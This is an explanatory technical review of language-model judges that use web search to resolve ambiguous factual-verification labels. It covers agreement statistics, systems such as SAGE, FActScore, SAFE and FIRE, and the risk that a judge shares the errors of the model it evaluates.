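# Language-model judges with web search: resolving ambiguous verification labels and testing for errors shared with the model under evaluation

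## Ambiguous verification labels and the models that judge them

Evaluators measure how often a language model gets its facts right by asking it questions and marking the answers. Each mark is a *verification label*, which records whether an answer, or one claim within it, is correct, incorrect or undecidable on the evidence. Where people have written an answer key in advance, marking mostly means comparing the answer with the key. But keys contain mistakes and go out of date, and long free-form answers make claims that the key doesn't cover. The label is then *ambiguous*, meaning that it is missing, disputed, outdated or open to more than one defensible reading. Evaluators increasingly give such answers to a second language model, which searches the web before labelling them.

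Language models learn from much the same text. If a judge has picked up the same mistake as the model it evaluates, it will accept the wrong answer, and an ambiguous label provides no reliable answer key to expose the error. Web search might prevent this by giving the judge documents to consult, so that it need not rely on its training. Researchers disagree about how much search helps, and their evidence is hard to interpret without first defining a few terms.

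### Subject, judge and the ways to be wrong

A model under evaluation, the *subject*, is asked "What is the most populous country in the world?" and answers "China". A second model, the *judge*, receives the question and the answer and returns a verdict of pass or fail. The judge should fail this answer because India has overtaken China. Passing it would be a *false accept*, and failing the answer "India" would be a *false reject*.

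*Parametric knowledge* is what a model holds in its trained weights, as opposed to text in its prompt. A *closed-book judge* judges claims using parametric knowledge alone, with no reference answer and no search. For example, it will accept the claim that George R. R. Martin created the character Arya Stark if its weights hold that fact. *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) used such a judge as a baseline, with a prompt that told the model to use only its own knowledge and to guess if unsure.

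A *search-grounded judge* retrieves web evidence and is instructed to base its verdict on it. Given the claim "Eric Trump's father is banned from ever becoming president", Kolli and colleagues' system found a New York Post article that called Donald Trump President-Elect and returned "Refuted". On 1,000 claims from FEVER, a standard fact-checking benchmark, GPT-4o mini reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.80 as a closed-book judge, without retrieved evidence, and 0.91 when it used web snippets.

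A *shared error* is a false accept that happens because the judge makes the same mistake as the subject, as when both learned the wrong answer "China" in training. A judge can also accept "China" because it relied on an old web page or had lenient instructions, but these are not shared errors. To measure how similar two models' mistakes are, researchers can have both answer the same questions and compute the *both-wrong agreement*, which is the percentage of questions missed by both models on which they give the same wrong answer. If the subject and judge both miss the same 50 questions and give the same wrong answer to 30 of them, the both-wrong agreement is 60%.

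To check the judge's verdicts, evaluators need a *human-checked sample*, a set of items whose correct labels people have established without seeing those verdicts. For the population question, a person looks up the current figures and writes down "India" before reading the judge's verdict. The judge may also decline to rule, which is called an *abstention*. The item then goes to a person or is left out of the score. Abstention is probably the best outcome for the claim "India is larger than China" when nothing indicates whether it refers to population or area.

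Agreement between a judge and a person, or between two people, needs a correction for luck. Suppose two raters mark 100 answers to the population question, each passes 95, and they fail different ones. They agree on 90 answers, which sounds high. But two raters who each passed 95% at random would agree on 90.5% of answers on average (0.95² + 0.05²). *Cohen's kappa* makes the correction:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

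Here A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater passes answers. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The two raters above score (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), three annotators reviewed a model judge's verdicts on the claims in 100 responses and endorsed 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.1% of them. The third annotator's chance-corrected agreement with the other two was close to zero because those two almost never disagreed with the judge. The paper treats the review as a limited check. The annotators also saw each verdict before giving their own, so this was not a human-checked sample in the sense above.

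How high a judge's kappa should be depends on how well people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.801 between pairs of human annotators, over 1,994 items with three annotations each, and 27 of the 54 model judges it tested reached the human range. On ambiguous items, the kappa between people is well below 0.8.

### Causes of ambiguity, and what a search can settle

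The simplest cause of an ambiguous label is missing evidence. An annotator wrote "not enough information" because the document or database they worked from did not cover the claim. Web search is the natural remedy, and Kolli and colleagues built their fact-checker around it. The program first links the names in a claim to entries in DBpedia, a public database of structured facts. It then collects the facts one step away from each entry and keeps the five most relevant. A classifier labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The program searches the web only for claims with the last label, which made up about 23% of test claims in one configuration. GPT-4o mini rewrites the claim as three to five queries, Google returns up to 100 snippets, and a classifier labels the claim using the best five.

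The team checked whether FEVER's "not enough information" labels were accurate. They drew 150 claims with that label for which their system had consistently found evidence, and asked two people and a language model whether the evidence was sufficient. At least one of the two people judged it sufficient in over 70% of cases.

That figure is less reliable than it looks. The two people agreed on 70.7% of the claims, and Fleiss' kappa, which is related to Cohen's kappa but can handle more than two raters, was 0.385. If they split on the other 29.3%, both accepted the evidence for only somewhat more than 40% of the claims. The sample also left out claims for which the search had found nothing. So a web search repairs many missing labels, but it replaces a sizeable share of them with disputed ones.

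The system's design made this worse, because the prompt for the web stage permits only "Supported" or "Refuted", so the judge has to choose one even when it finds no evidence. Kolli and colleagues acknowledge that the system has no proper way to report that evidence is missing. Accuracy was 93.1% in their main test, which excluded the "not enough information" claims from FEVER, and 70.2% when that third label was included.

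Search is best at resolving ambiguity caused by a changed fact. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) opens with the example of SelfAware, a 2023 benchmark whose answer key still gives China as the most populous country. The paper takes the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks, retrieves the current answers from the web, and compares them with the answer keys. As of July 2025, the keys were out of date for between 24% (Natural Questions) and 64% (BoolQ) of these time-sensitive questions, and for a smaller share of each whole benchmark.

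Outdated answer keys cause false rejects, in which a model gives the current answer and is marked wrong. Across eight models, this happened on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. GPT-4o mini was among the worst affected, presumably because it had learned more of the newer facts.

Search does not fully fix this. Annotators checked a sample of the retrieved answers and found that 89.5% reflected the evidence behind them, so about one replacement label in ten did not match its source. They did not check whether the sources were correct. Outdated text can also lead a model to outdated answers. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B matched current facts 2.7 points more often than it matched BoolQ's outdated answer key. With the passage, it matched the key 12.2 points more often than current facts.

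Search helps much less when a question has several right answers. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), a study of how to detect unsupported claims in machine-written text, gave its annotators the example "India is larger than China". One article says that India has more people, and another says that China has more land. Both are accurate and a search would return both, but the label would still be ambiguous because the articles don't show whether the claim is about population or land area.

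Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, work out what happens when evaluators force raters to pick one answer to such an item. Let θ* be the distribution of replies that raters would give if they could tick every option they found reasonable and never made a slip. A matrix E describes the slips. A matrix F describes how somebody who finds several options reasonable settles on one. The distribution of labels that evaluators actually collect is then

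O = F(Eθ*)

Suppose that no rater makes a mistake, and that 40% of raters find only "correct" reasonable, 20% find only "incorrect" reasonable, and 40% find both reasonable. If three quarters of the last group choose "correct", the vote is 70% for "correct". If only a quarter of them do, it is 50%. The raters interpret the item the same way in both cases and differ only in how they break ties. A judge that breaks ties differently from the raters will look inaccurate even if it interprets the item as they do.

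This can lead evaluators to choose the wrong judge. When five commercial models rated the toxicity of online comments, the judge chosen using the usual agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one Guerdan and colleagues chose by accounting for multiple readings. The gap may well be smaller on factual questions, such as population figures, which are less a matter of opinion than toxicity is.

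A label can also be ambiguous because people with the same evidence disagree about how much support is enough. The Irish bookmaker Paddy Power deleted an offensive tweet, and a spokesperson said that it was a joke and "no offense was meant". A news summary reported that the company had apologised, and *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists the item among those that nobody can label with confidence. Further searching might turn up a plainer apology, but it would not settle whether this statement counts as one.

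Metropolitansky and Larson give the most detailed breakdown of such disagreement. Five annotators labelled 560 claims from machine-written answers about the news. A claim counted as supported if the articles stated or strongly implied it. Annotators who doubted whether some evidence was strong enough had to choose the label they leaned towards and tick a box for uncertainty. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.49 overall. It was 0.68 for the 56% of claims that no annotator marked as uncertain and 0.38 for the rest.

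The pair then reviewed the disagreements. Some were mistakes and others were reasonable differences in how people had read the claim or the evidence, but they did not report how many there were of each. A majority vote decided the final label for 81% of the claims. One author decided the rest, where the claim needed articles that the hired annotators did not have, there was no majority, or the annotators had erred. This is a sensible way to finish a dataset, but it means that up to a fifth of the ground-truth labels rest on one person's reading.

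The remaining cause is annotator error: the annotator missed a sentence or misapplied a rule even though the question and the standard were both clear. If the label concerns the world, a search can reveal the error by finding a source that contradicts the label. If it concerns whether a particular document supports a claim, the remedy is to reread the document.

### How evaluators find ambiguous labels

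A bad label in a dataset looks just like a good one, and having people reread every item is expensive. A tick-box for uncertainty, as in the news study, flags some doubtful cases during annotation. For finished benchmarks, Seo and colleagues used language models to choose which items people should recheck.

The dataset draws on 14 fact-checking benchmarks, covering areas from news and conversation to medicine and law. Each item has a document, a statement, and a label indicating whether the document supports the statement. A language model first discarded about 42% of the examples because their statements could not be checked as written, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept". A text-overlap filter removed another 3% that merely copied the document. Balancing the labels left 1,749 items.

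Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) then ruled on every item and wrote out their reasons. For the 40% of items on which at least one of them contradicted the human label, three judges examined the reasoning, each scoring a single aspect as 0 or 1:

- Completeness: does the response check every part of the statement?
- Logical coherence: does the reasoning lead to the verdict that the response gives?
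- Faithfulness: is each step of inference sound in itself?

An item went forward only if all three judges gave it a 1. All three were GPT-4o mini under different prompts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges would be.

This left 344 items, 19.7% of the total, for people to read. Two annotators read each item, taking about four minutes per item, and judged whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. If both found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, the benchmark's label was wrong. This was the case for 117 items (6.7% of all 1,749). If both found the reasoning incorrect and nothing debatable, the model had erred, as it did on 68 items. The other 159 items (9.1%) counted as ambiguous. The annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the items in the first round, and a second round separated slips from real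 disagreements. Wrong and ambiguous labels together make up about 16% of all items.

Of the 159 ambiguous items, 38% were ambiguous because the document left out context. In one, the document calls a photographer "Richardson" and the statement calls him Terry Richardson. Another 20% needed outside knowledge, for instance that a certain phonetic symbol stands for the Spanish ñ. A search could supply both facts, but the label was supposed to record whether *the document* supports the statement, and the dispute is over whether outside facts may count towards that. A search would help little with the 30% that were ambiguous because of wording, or the 10% that involved rounding, such as whether 1000.3 is the same as 1000.

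Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous items and rescored nine fact verifiers by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements. The top five changed as follows.

| Verifier | F1 before cleaning | Rank | F1 after cleaning | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
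| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained specially for this task, appeared to beat o1 and two other much larger reasoning models with the original labels, but lost to all three with the cleaned labels. On the ambiguous items alone, MiniCheck came first with 30.9, while o1 scored 9.4, below the far weaker Llama 3.1 8B at 13.5. The two strongest models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the clean items and 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

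Seo and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks follow different conventions for borderline cases, which is plausible. Their selection method must also explain part of the result. An item could enter the ambiguous set only if at least one of four large models had contradicted its label, so other large models were likely to score poorly against those labels.

The cleaned ranking is biased in a similar way. Labels could be corrected only where a large model's verdict differed from them, which moves the labels towards the verdicts large models tend to give. The team left the four models out of the comparison to avoid bias, but that does not remove the effect of whatever those four have in common with o1 or Claude. The screening also missed any item where the benchmark's label and all four models were wrong together, because such items passed as clean and nobody read them.

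The 16% figure should not be generalized far either, as the team warns, because they had already filtered out the vaguest statements, rebalanced the labels and left four fifths of the items unread. The change in ranking is a more reliable finding, since it requires only that some labels were bad and that they did not hurt all models' scores equally.

### What the judge's mistakes do to a score

An invented example shows how much a judge can change a result. A benchmark has 1,000 items. Of these, 840 have sound labels, and the evaluated model gets 600 of them right. The other 160 have ambiguous labels, so the evaluators send the model's answers to a judge. Later, a panel of people determines the true labels for the 160 without seeing the judge's verdicts, and finds that the model got 80 right and 80 wrong.

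| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right answers | 76 | 4 |
| 80 wrong answers | 24 | 56 |

The judge gave the subject credit for 100 answers when it had earned credit for 80, so the subject's score is 70.0% instead of 68.0%. The 24 false accepts raise the score and the 4 false rejects lower it, so the score reflects only the difference between them. A judge that made 24 errors of each kind would be less accurate but would leave the score correct.

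On the 160 ambiguous items, the judge passed 30% of the wrong answers but failed only 5% of the right ones, and this imbalance inflates the score. Agreement figures make the problem look small. The judge matched the panel on 82.5% of these items, with a kappa of 0.65, which many evaluators would accept. Over the whole benchmark, 972 of its 1,000 marks were correct.

If the judge inflated every subject's score by 2 points, the ranking would not change. But it can distort the ranking if it is more lenient towards some subjects than others. Suppose a second subject also has a true score of 68.0% but makes mistakes of a kind that the judge seldom makes. The judge passes only 8 of its 80 wrong answers and again fails 4 right ones, so this subject scores 68.4%, which is 1.6 points below the first subject even though the two are equally accurate.

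The counts do not show why the judge passed those 24 answers. If it made the same mistakes as the subject, a judge with different training might catch them. If it relied on an outdated web page, another judge that reads the same page may pass the same answers. The panel may also have had to choose between two defensible readings on some of the 160 items. If so, the evaluators would do better to report those items separately than to count them as the judge's errors.

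## How a judge with web search reaches a verdict

A search-grounded judge calls a language model several times for each answer. The model writes search queries in some calls, processes the results in others, and gives the verdict in the last. Kolli and colleagues' fact-checker writes all its queries at once. Other designs, such as SAGE (Search-AuGmented Evaluation), read the first results before choosing the next query. SAGE marks short answers to factual questions without an answer key. The SAGE paper (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) includes the system's prompts, examples of its failures, and ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system at a time.

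### One ambiguous item, step by step

One test question was "When does the new Royal Liverpool Hospital open before redevelopment?" The wording is muddled. The hospital moved into a new building in 1978 and into a newer one in 2022, and "new" could describe either. The subject answered 2022. The human raters took the question to mean the 1978 opening, so they marked the answer wrong. SAGE went through these steps:

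1. **First query.** The judge model received the question without the subject's answer. Its instructions told it to pick out key names and dates and to consider whether the question was ambiguous. It wrote the query "Royal Liverpool Hospital original opening date before redevelopment".
2. **Search.** The program sent the query to Serper, a paid service that returns Google results, and kept up to three snippets, each with a title, a short text and a web address.
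3. **Summary.** The model condensed the snippets. The hospital had opened in 1978, after services moved there from the old infirmary.
4. **Reflection.** The model now saw the subject's answer for the first time and compared it with the summary. It noted that the answer gave 2022 and the evidence gave 1978. The prompt for this step asks for gaps in the evidence and forbids a verdict.
5. **Refined query.** Using the summary and the reflection, the model wrote a second query, "Royal Liverpool Hospital redevelopment opening date 2022".
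6. **Second round.** The new snippets confirmed that the hospital had reopened in 2022. The second reflection noted that the question nevertheless asked about the original opening.
7. **Verdict.** The model received the question, the answer and the accumulated notes. It returned "True" with an explanation, which was a false accept.

In plain notation, let x be the question, y the subject's answer, M a memory that starts empty, and N the number of rounds:

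```
for each round from 1 to N:
    q = Query(x, M)
    E = Summarise(Search(q))
    r = Reflect(x, y, E)
    add (q, E, r) to M
verdict, reasons = Judge(x, y, M)
```

The same language model performs Query, Summarise, Reflect and Judge with different prompts. The number of rounds, N, is 3 by default, although the published trace of the hospital item shows only two.

Because M is empty in the first round, the first query depends on the question alone. Including the subject's answer could bias the results, since search engines favour pages that match the words of the query. For example, when asked who sings the theme song of the show *Half & Half*, one subject answered Erica Campbell. A search for "Half & Half theme song Erica Campbell" will tend to return pages that mention her, and if a false belief is common enough for language models to have learned it, some of those pages may well repeat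 it. SAGE started from the question, found sources that named Melonie Daniels, and rejected the answer.

The protection weakens after the first round because the reflection discusses the subject's answer and the next query draws on the reflection. That is probably how "2022" got into the second hospital query, which then returned pages confirming that something had opened in 2022. It is unclear from the trace whether this misled the judge or whether the judge would have misread the question anyway. The leak is sometimes useful, as when a subject answered that the last perfect game in baseball took place in 2012 and SAGE refined its query to search for perfect games "after 2012", a sensible way to test that answer. None of the ablations compares a neutral first query with one that contains the subject's answer, so the case for keeping the first query neutral rests on reasoning alone.

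The final prompt also lets the judge use its own knowledge, but only if the evidence is inconclusive. In that case, the judge may return "True" if it is confident in the answer. So when a search finds little, SAGE can become a closed-book judge, and a false belief it shares with the subject can decide the verdict.

### What each part adds, and what it costs

Three graduate researchers marked 300 answers from each subject on each of two benchmarks: AmbigQA, whose questions have several valid answers, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one source. The researchers saw the answer key, and their majority vote set the label. The table gives Cohen's kappa between those labels and the judge's verdicts, with one model as both subject and judge. That model is GPT-4o-mini, although its label in the paper is "GPT-4o", the name of a larger model. Under "one search", the judge bases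 its verdict on the top three snippets alone. "One round" adds the summary and the reflection, and "three rounds" is the full system.

| Search engine | AmbigQA, one search | AmbigQA, one round | AmbigQA, three rounds | HotpotQA, one search | HotpotQA, one round | HotpotQA, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serper (Google) | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Brave | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
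| Tavily | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Without search, the same judge scored 0.38 on both benchmarks. A single Google search accounts for about half of the improvement on AmbigQA. Badshah and colleagues attribute the further gain from reflection to fewer false accepts, because the judge checks whether the snippets are on topic before relying on them. On 300 items, a kappa of this size has a standard error of roughly 0.04 to 0.05. The step from 0.65 to 0.74 could therefore be partly luck, but the rise from 0.65 to 0.91 is far too large for that.

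The choice of search engine matters about as much as the extra rounds. With Tavily, the full system reaches only 0.70 on AmbigQA, which is less than a single round achieves with Google. More rounds help with every engine, which the paper presents as a sign of robustness, but an evaluator who switches engines cannot assume that the 0.91 still holds. The wording of the prompts matters much less. Removing the worked examples lowered kappa by 0.03 on each benchmark.

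Agreement dipped slightly at two rounds and declined again at four, so more rounds are not always better. The team attributes the dip to off-topic second queries and the later decline to redundant sources that fill up the context. Both explanations are plausible, but no ablation isolates either. In a sample of 100 of SAGE's errors, the team rated 77 of the first queries as fully on topic, compared with 69 of the second and 70 of the third, so refinement did not make the queries more relevant in these cases.

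The 0.91 probably makes the judge look better than it is. The team seems to have chosen three rounds after seeing results on the same two benchmarks, and no other pairing of subject and judge scored higher. The same judge scored 0.80 on answers from GPT-3.5 and 0.75 on answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three of these models date from before 2025, so newer judges may well do better. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, scored 0.67 as a judge on AmbigQA.

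The labels also limit how far the test's results apply to ambiguous items. The raters accepted any answer that matched at least one entry in the answer key, and with that key they agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of at least 0.95). A judge meant for ambiguous labels will mostly face items without such a key, on which people agree much less.

Judging an answer takes three searches and ten model calls, with three calls in each of three rounds and one for the verdict. This takes about 27 seconds, including 3 for the searches, compared with under 2 seconds for a closed-book verdict. At prices from April 2026, SAGE costs $0.0043 per answer, or $1.28 for 300. In *TALE*, a preprint on the same system, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025) count 4,410 input tokens and 989 output tokens per answer, which cost $0.00126 at GPT-4o-mini's prices. Search fees therefore make up about 70% of the total,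 though with a more expensive judge the tokens would cost more than the searches. They estimate that marking 300 answers by hand would take 15 hours and cost $225.

### Long answers, one claim at a time

SAGE gives each answer a single verdict. When asked which of two tennis players was born first, one model under evaluation correctly named Sherwood Stewart but gave his birth year as 1957 instead of 1946. SAGE's reflection noted the error, and the judge passed the answer. A single verdict is reasonable for a short question, but it would reveal little about the accuracy of a biography, which contains dozens of such details. Evaluators split long answers into claims and check each one separately for this reason.

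Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, divided model-written biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Even a sentence is too large a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. If A(y) is the list of facts in an answer y, and C is a source that readers trust, the answer's score is

f(y) = (number of facts in A(y) that C supports) / (number of facts in A(y))

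The subject's FActScore is its average score over the prompts it answers. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether C supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that C contains no contradictions. Biographies checked against Wikipedia roughly satisfy these assumptions, which is why the team chose them. Items with ambiguous labels often violate the first. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, restates all three.

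By this measure, human annotators gave ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. Annotation cost $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version that retrieves passages from the source and has a language model check each fact against them. It estimated the human scores with an error below 2%. False accepts and false rejects can cancel out in the overall score, so this low error is weak evidence that individual verdicts are correct. The score also doesn't penalize omissions, so the model being evaluated can raise it by writing less.

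In 2024, Wei and colleagues moved the checking from Wikipedia to the open web with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. As *HalluLens* (2025) describes it, SAFE splits an answer into facts and checks them using GPT-3.5 Turbo with Google results. It runs a fixed number of searches for each fact before giving a verdict. SAFE's benchmark also corrects for omissions by counting an answer's supported facts relative to the length that people prefer.

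Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, object that many claims do not need so many searches. In their system, a single model call either rules on the claim or asks for more evidence. With c as the claim, E as the evidence so far and k as the model's parametric knowledge,

f(c, E, k) = a verdict if the model is confident, and a new search query otherwise

E, the set of search results, is empty at the start, so a confident model never searches, even if it remembers the same mistake that the subject made. If the model does search, the program adds the results to E and calls the model again. Once the model reaches a limit on the number of searches, it must give a verdict. Xie and colleagues found that models tend to repeat their queries, so the program also stops searching when consecutive queries or results are nearly identical.

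On 559 claims, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, FIRE cost $0.34 and took 1.25 hours, while SAFE cost $3.36 and took 4.25 hours. Their accuracy was similar overall. FIRE's F1 score on false claims was 0.08 lower than SAFE's on FacTool-QA and 0.02 and 0.06 higher on the other two datasets. But these datasets are a weak test of how much search helps. With GPT-4o as the judge, turning search off lowered FIRE's F1 score on false claims by 0.11 on FacTool-QA and slightly raised it on the other two. Xie and colleagues suspect that those two consist mostly of common knowledge.

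Fang and Mackenzie (2026) were more concerned with control over the search itself. Their demonstration system, *FactSearch*, writes two queries per claim and sends them to its own copy of SearXNG, an open-source program that here combines results from five search engines. With GPT-4 as the judge, it labelled 91.1% of claims correctly in a set of 50 answers, compared with 84.1% for FacTool, a 2023 system that uses Google. With GPT-5.2 it reached 92.7%. The FacTool figure comes from the 2023 paper, so changes in GPT-4 or in the web since then may explain part of the gap. For whole answers, FactSearch scored 80% with GPT-4 and FacTool 78%, a difference of one answer. FactSearch costs about $0.018 for an answer with five claims.

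One of its results is worrying for anyone trying to avoid false accepts. Of the whole answers the system passed, 76.9% were correct, compared with 87.5% for FacTool. Fang and Mackenzie attribute the lower share to caution, because their system rejects a claim when sources conflict. But caution should raise this share, since a strict judge passes fewer wrong answers. When they discuss models that check their own answers, they treat the same statistic as a sign of excessive leniency.

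Claim-by-claim judges also lack SAGE's neutral first query. They start from the subject's statement, so if it is false, the query is likely to contain the error. FactSearch's second query is meant to reduce this bias, but the paper does not measure whether it does.

### Choices a designer makes

Claims can be too large or too small to check. When Xie and colleagues reviewed 135 claims that their system had got wrong, they found that there was often too little evidence for long claims with many parts. They recommend limiting each claim to one to three pieces of information. But 13 of the failures were fragments containing no claim, such as the bare name "Elvis Presley". Splitting text into claims can also remove context, as in a claim about how many sons "he" had. Another 46 were unclear, debatable or wrongly labelled in the dataset. Including the 13 fragments, 59 of the system's apparent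 errors (about 44%) were at least partly due to problems with the items themselves.

SAGE and FIRE give the judge search snippets, which use few tokens and are often sufficient. But a snippet cannot show that something is missing from the rest of a page. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims by PerplexityAI. For 13 of them, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the claim. Another 7 could be identified only by reading the whole page, often because it lacked a fact that it should have contained. For example, PerplexityAI listed the 1934 film *Cleopatra* among the actress Julia Faye's notable films, but neither Wikipedia page mentions the other. Full pages use more tokens, however, and if long contexts explain SAGE's decline at four rounds, full pages could also make the judge less accurate.

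A designer must also decide which sources to allow. To save money, *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE's procedure. Counts of supported claims from the two versions had a correlation of 0.93, and counts of unsupported claims 0.82. The paper's conclusion that the change had very little impact is too generous, because longer answers tend to contain more claims of both kinds, which would produce some correlation anyway. The match is also weaker for unsupported claims, which evaluators most need to find. Wikipedia leaves out many true facts, and a judge restricted to it may reject them. The open web has fewer gaps but more unreliable pages, and SAGE does not weigh the credibility of its sources.

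Some correct answers change over time. SAGE's test questions included "Where is EMNLP this year?", about a conference on language processing. The correct answer was Suzhou in 2025 and is a location in Hungary in 2026. If an evaluator reruns the judge in 2026 on an answer saved in 2025, the judge may reject "Suzhou" unless the search excludes later pages. SAGE's search step takes only a query and no cut-off date. An evaluator needs current pages to check whether an answer is true today, but fixed sources to check whether the model under evaluation has departed from its training data. *HalluLens* uses this distinction to separate its long-answer test from SAFE's.

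SAGE, FIRE and FactSearch all return one of two labels, so a judge must choose one even when it cannot tell which is correct. SAGE's prompt mentions "insufficient information" as a possible response, but the output format allows only "True" or "False". To fit their datasets to two labels, Xie and colleagues removed the claims that annotators had marked "not supported" from two of the datasets. This excludes many of the items for which an undecidable verdict would be useful. Such a verdict would also have been useful for the claim that vaccines are engineered to produce better immunity than natural infection. FactSearch labelled it "not factual", with the explanation that this is often but not always the case.

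*LLMpedia* (2026) checks claims from an encyclopedia written by a language model. Its judge can answer "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient", and the paper reports 30.5% of the claims as unverifiable. A human expert reviewed 99 of the judge's verdicts on Wikipedia evidence, 33 of each kind, and considered only 24 of the 99 claims refuted, so the expert must have overturned at least 9 of the 33 "refuted" verdicts. The usual dispute was whether the evidence contradicted the claim or did not mention it. The expert saw each verdict before responding, so an independent review might have found more disagreement. An "insufficient" option is still better than a forced choice, but evaluators should check "refuted" verdicts especially carefully.

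A judge that knows which model wrote an answer might favour it, and withholding the name has no drawback. SAGE's final prompt does not name the subject, and the human raters saw anonymised answers in random order. But a model's style may still identify it. The answers SAGE receives also include the subject's step-by-step reasoning, which gives the judge more clues about who wrote them and more arguments that might persuade it. A designer could send only the final answer, but the judge would then miss errors in the reasoning, such as the one about Sherwood Stewart's birth year.

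Storing the evidence lets evaluators separate changes in the judge from changes in the search results. Fang and Mackenzie note that commercial search services change their rankings without explanation and return different results by date and location. Running SearXNG lets them control the settings, though they acknowledge that the web itself still changes. SAGE produced the same scores on two different days, but that doesn't show whether they would stay the same a year later. An evaluator who saves the queries, snippets, dates and raw verdicts can test a new judge on the same evidence.

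Saved outputs also help expose ordinary programming errors. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, used Claude Haiku 4.5, without search, to judge a small model's answers to trivia questions. Their first run recorded 190 verdicts of "CORRECT", 10 of "RETRACTED" and none of "INCORRECT". They knew this was impossible because they had read wrong answers in the transcripts. Their program searched each verdict for "CORRECT" before searching for "INCORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the program recorded every "INCORRECT" verdict as "CORRECT".

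They fixed the program by making it match whole words and test for "INCORRECT" first. Because they had saved the subject's answers, they only had to rerun the judge, which took minutes. In a study of shared errors, this bug would have made the judge appear to repeat all of the subject's mistakes. The bug was easy to notice because it removed an entire category of verdicts. A bug that altered one verdict in ten would have produced plausible totals, and evaluators would probably have found it only by comparing the judge's raw replies with the recorded labels.

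## The case that web search frees the judge from the subject's errors

A closed-book judge that relies on the same outdated figure for China's population as the subject will mark the subject's wrong answer correct. If the judge must instead base its verdict on a current population table, it compares the answer with a figure that came from neither model, which reveals the mistake.

There is good evidence that closed-book judges accept mistakes they share with the subject. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which used models to judge one another on the HELM benchmark suite, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. It marked wrong answers as correct when it agreed with them, and it overstated accuracy most for models from its own provider or family. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) cites the limits of a judge's training data as a reason to add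 web search. However, its judge, like FIRE, searches only when it is uncertain, so search does not correct mistakes the judge is confident about.

### The argument and its three conditions

A small model of false accepts makes the argument precise. Consider only the answers that the subject got wrong because of a false belief. Let *s* be the chance that the judge holds the same belief, so that a closed-book judge passes a share *s* of these answers. For a search-grounded judge, let *u* be the chance that it sets the evidence aside and rules from memory, *w* the chance that the retrieved pages repeat the subject's mistake, and *r* the chance that it misreads accurate pages as support for the answer. If these chances are independent, then

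P(false accept) = u·s + (1 − u)·[w + (1 − w)·r]

Search removes the shared error only if three conditions hold:

1. The judge follows the evidence over its memory, so *u* is close to zero.
2. The evidence does not carry the same mistake as the subject, so *w* is close to zero.
3. Errors in reading the evidence are unrelated to the subject's errors, so *r* is no higher on these answers than on any others.

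In an invented example where *s* is 0.6, a closed-book judge passes 60% of the wrong answers. If *u* is 0.1 and *w* and *r* are both 0.05, a search-grounded judge passes about 15%. But if the mistake is a popular one and *w* is 0.4, the search-grounded judge passes 45%, and most of the benefit of search is lost.

All of these chances apply to items that the subject got wrong, so the conditions are harder to meet than they look. Web pages could be right about 99% of facts and *w* could still be high, because the subject may have learned its mistakes from the same pages that the search returns. Similarly, a judge probably relies on its memory most when its confidence is high, and its confidence may be very high for a falsehood that appeared many times in its training data.

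There is some evidence against the first condition. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), judges given a reference answer that conflicted with their memory tended to favour their memory, and the problem nearly vanished when the two matched. The evidence on the third condition is mixed. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. But *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) found that judges with source documents caught induced errors in their own model's answers about as often as other judges did.

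If the argument is right, what a judge reads should matter more than which model it is. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested this with supplied documents instead of web search. It ran three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, with and without the source text that each claim was supposed to match. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items that a judge flags and the share of sound items that it leaves alone, with chance at 0.5. On the LLM-AggreFact dataset, the judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, so the worst judge with the source did far better than the best judge without it.

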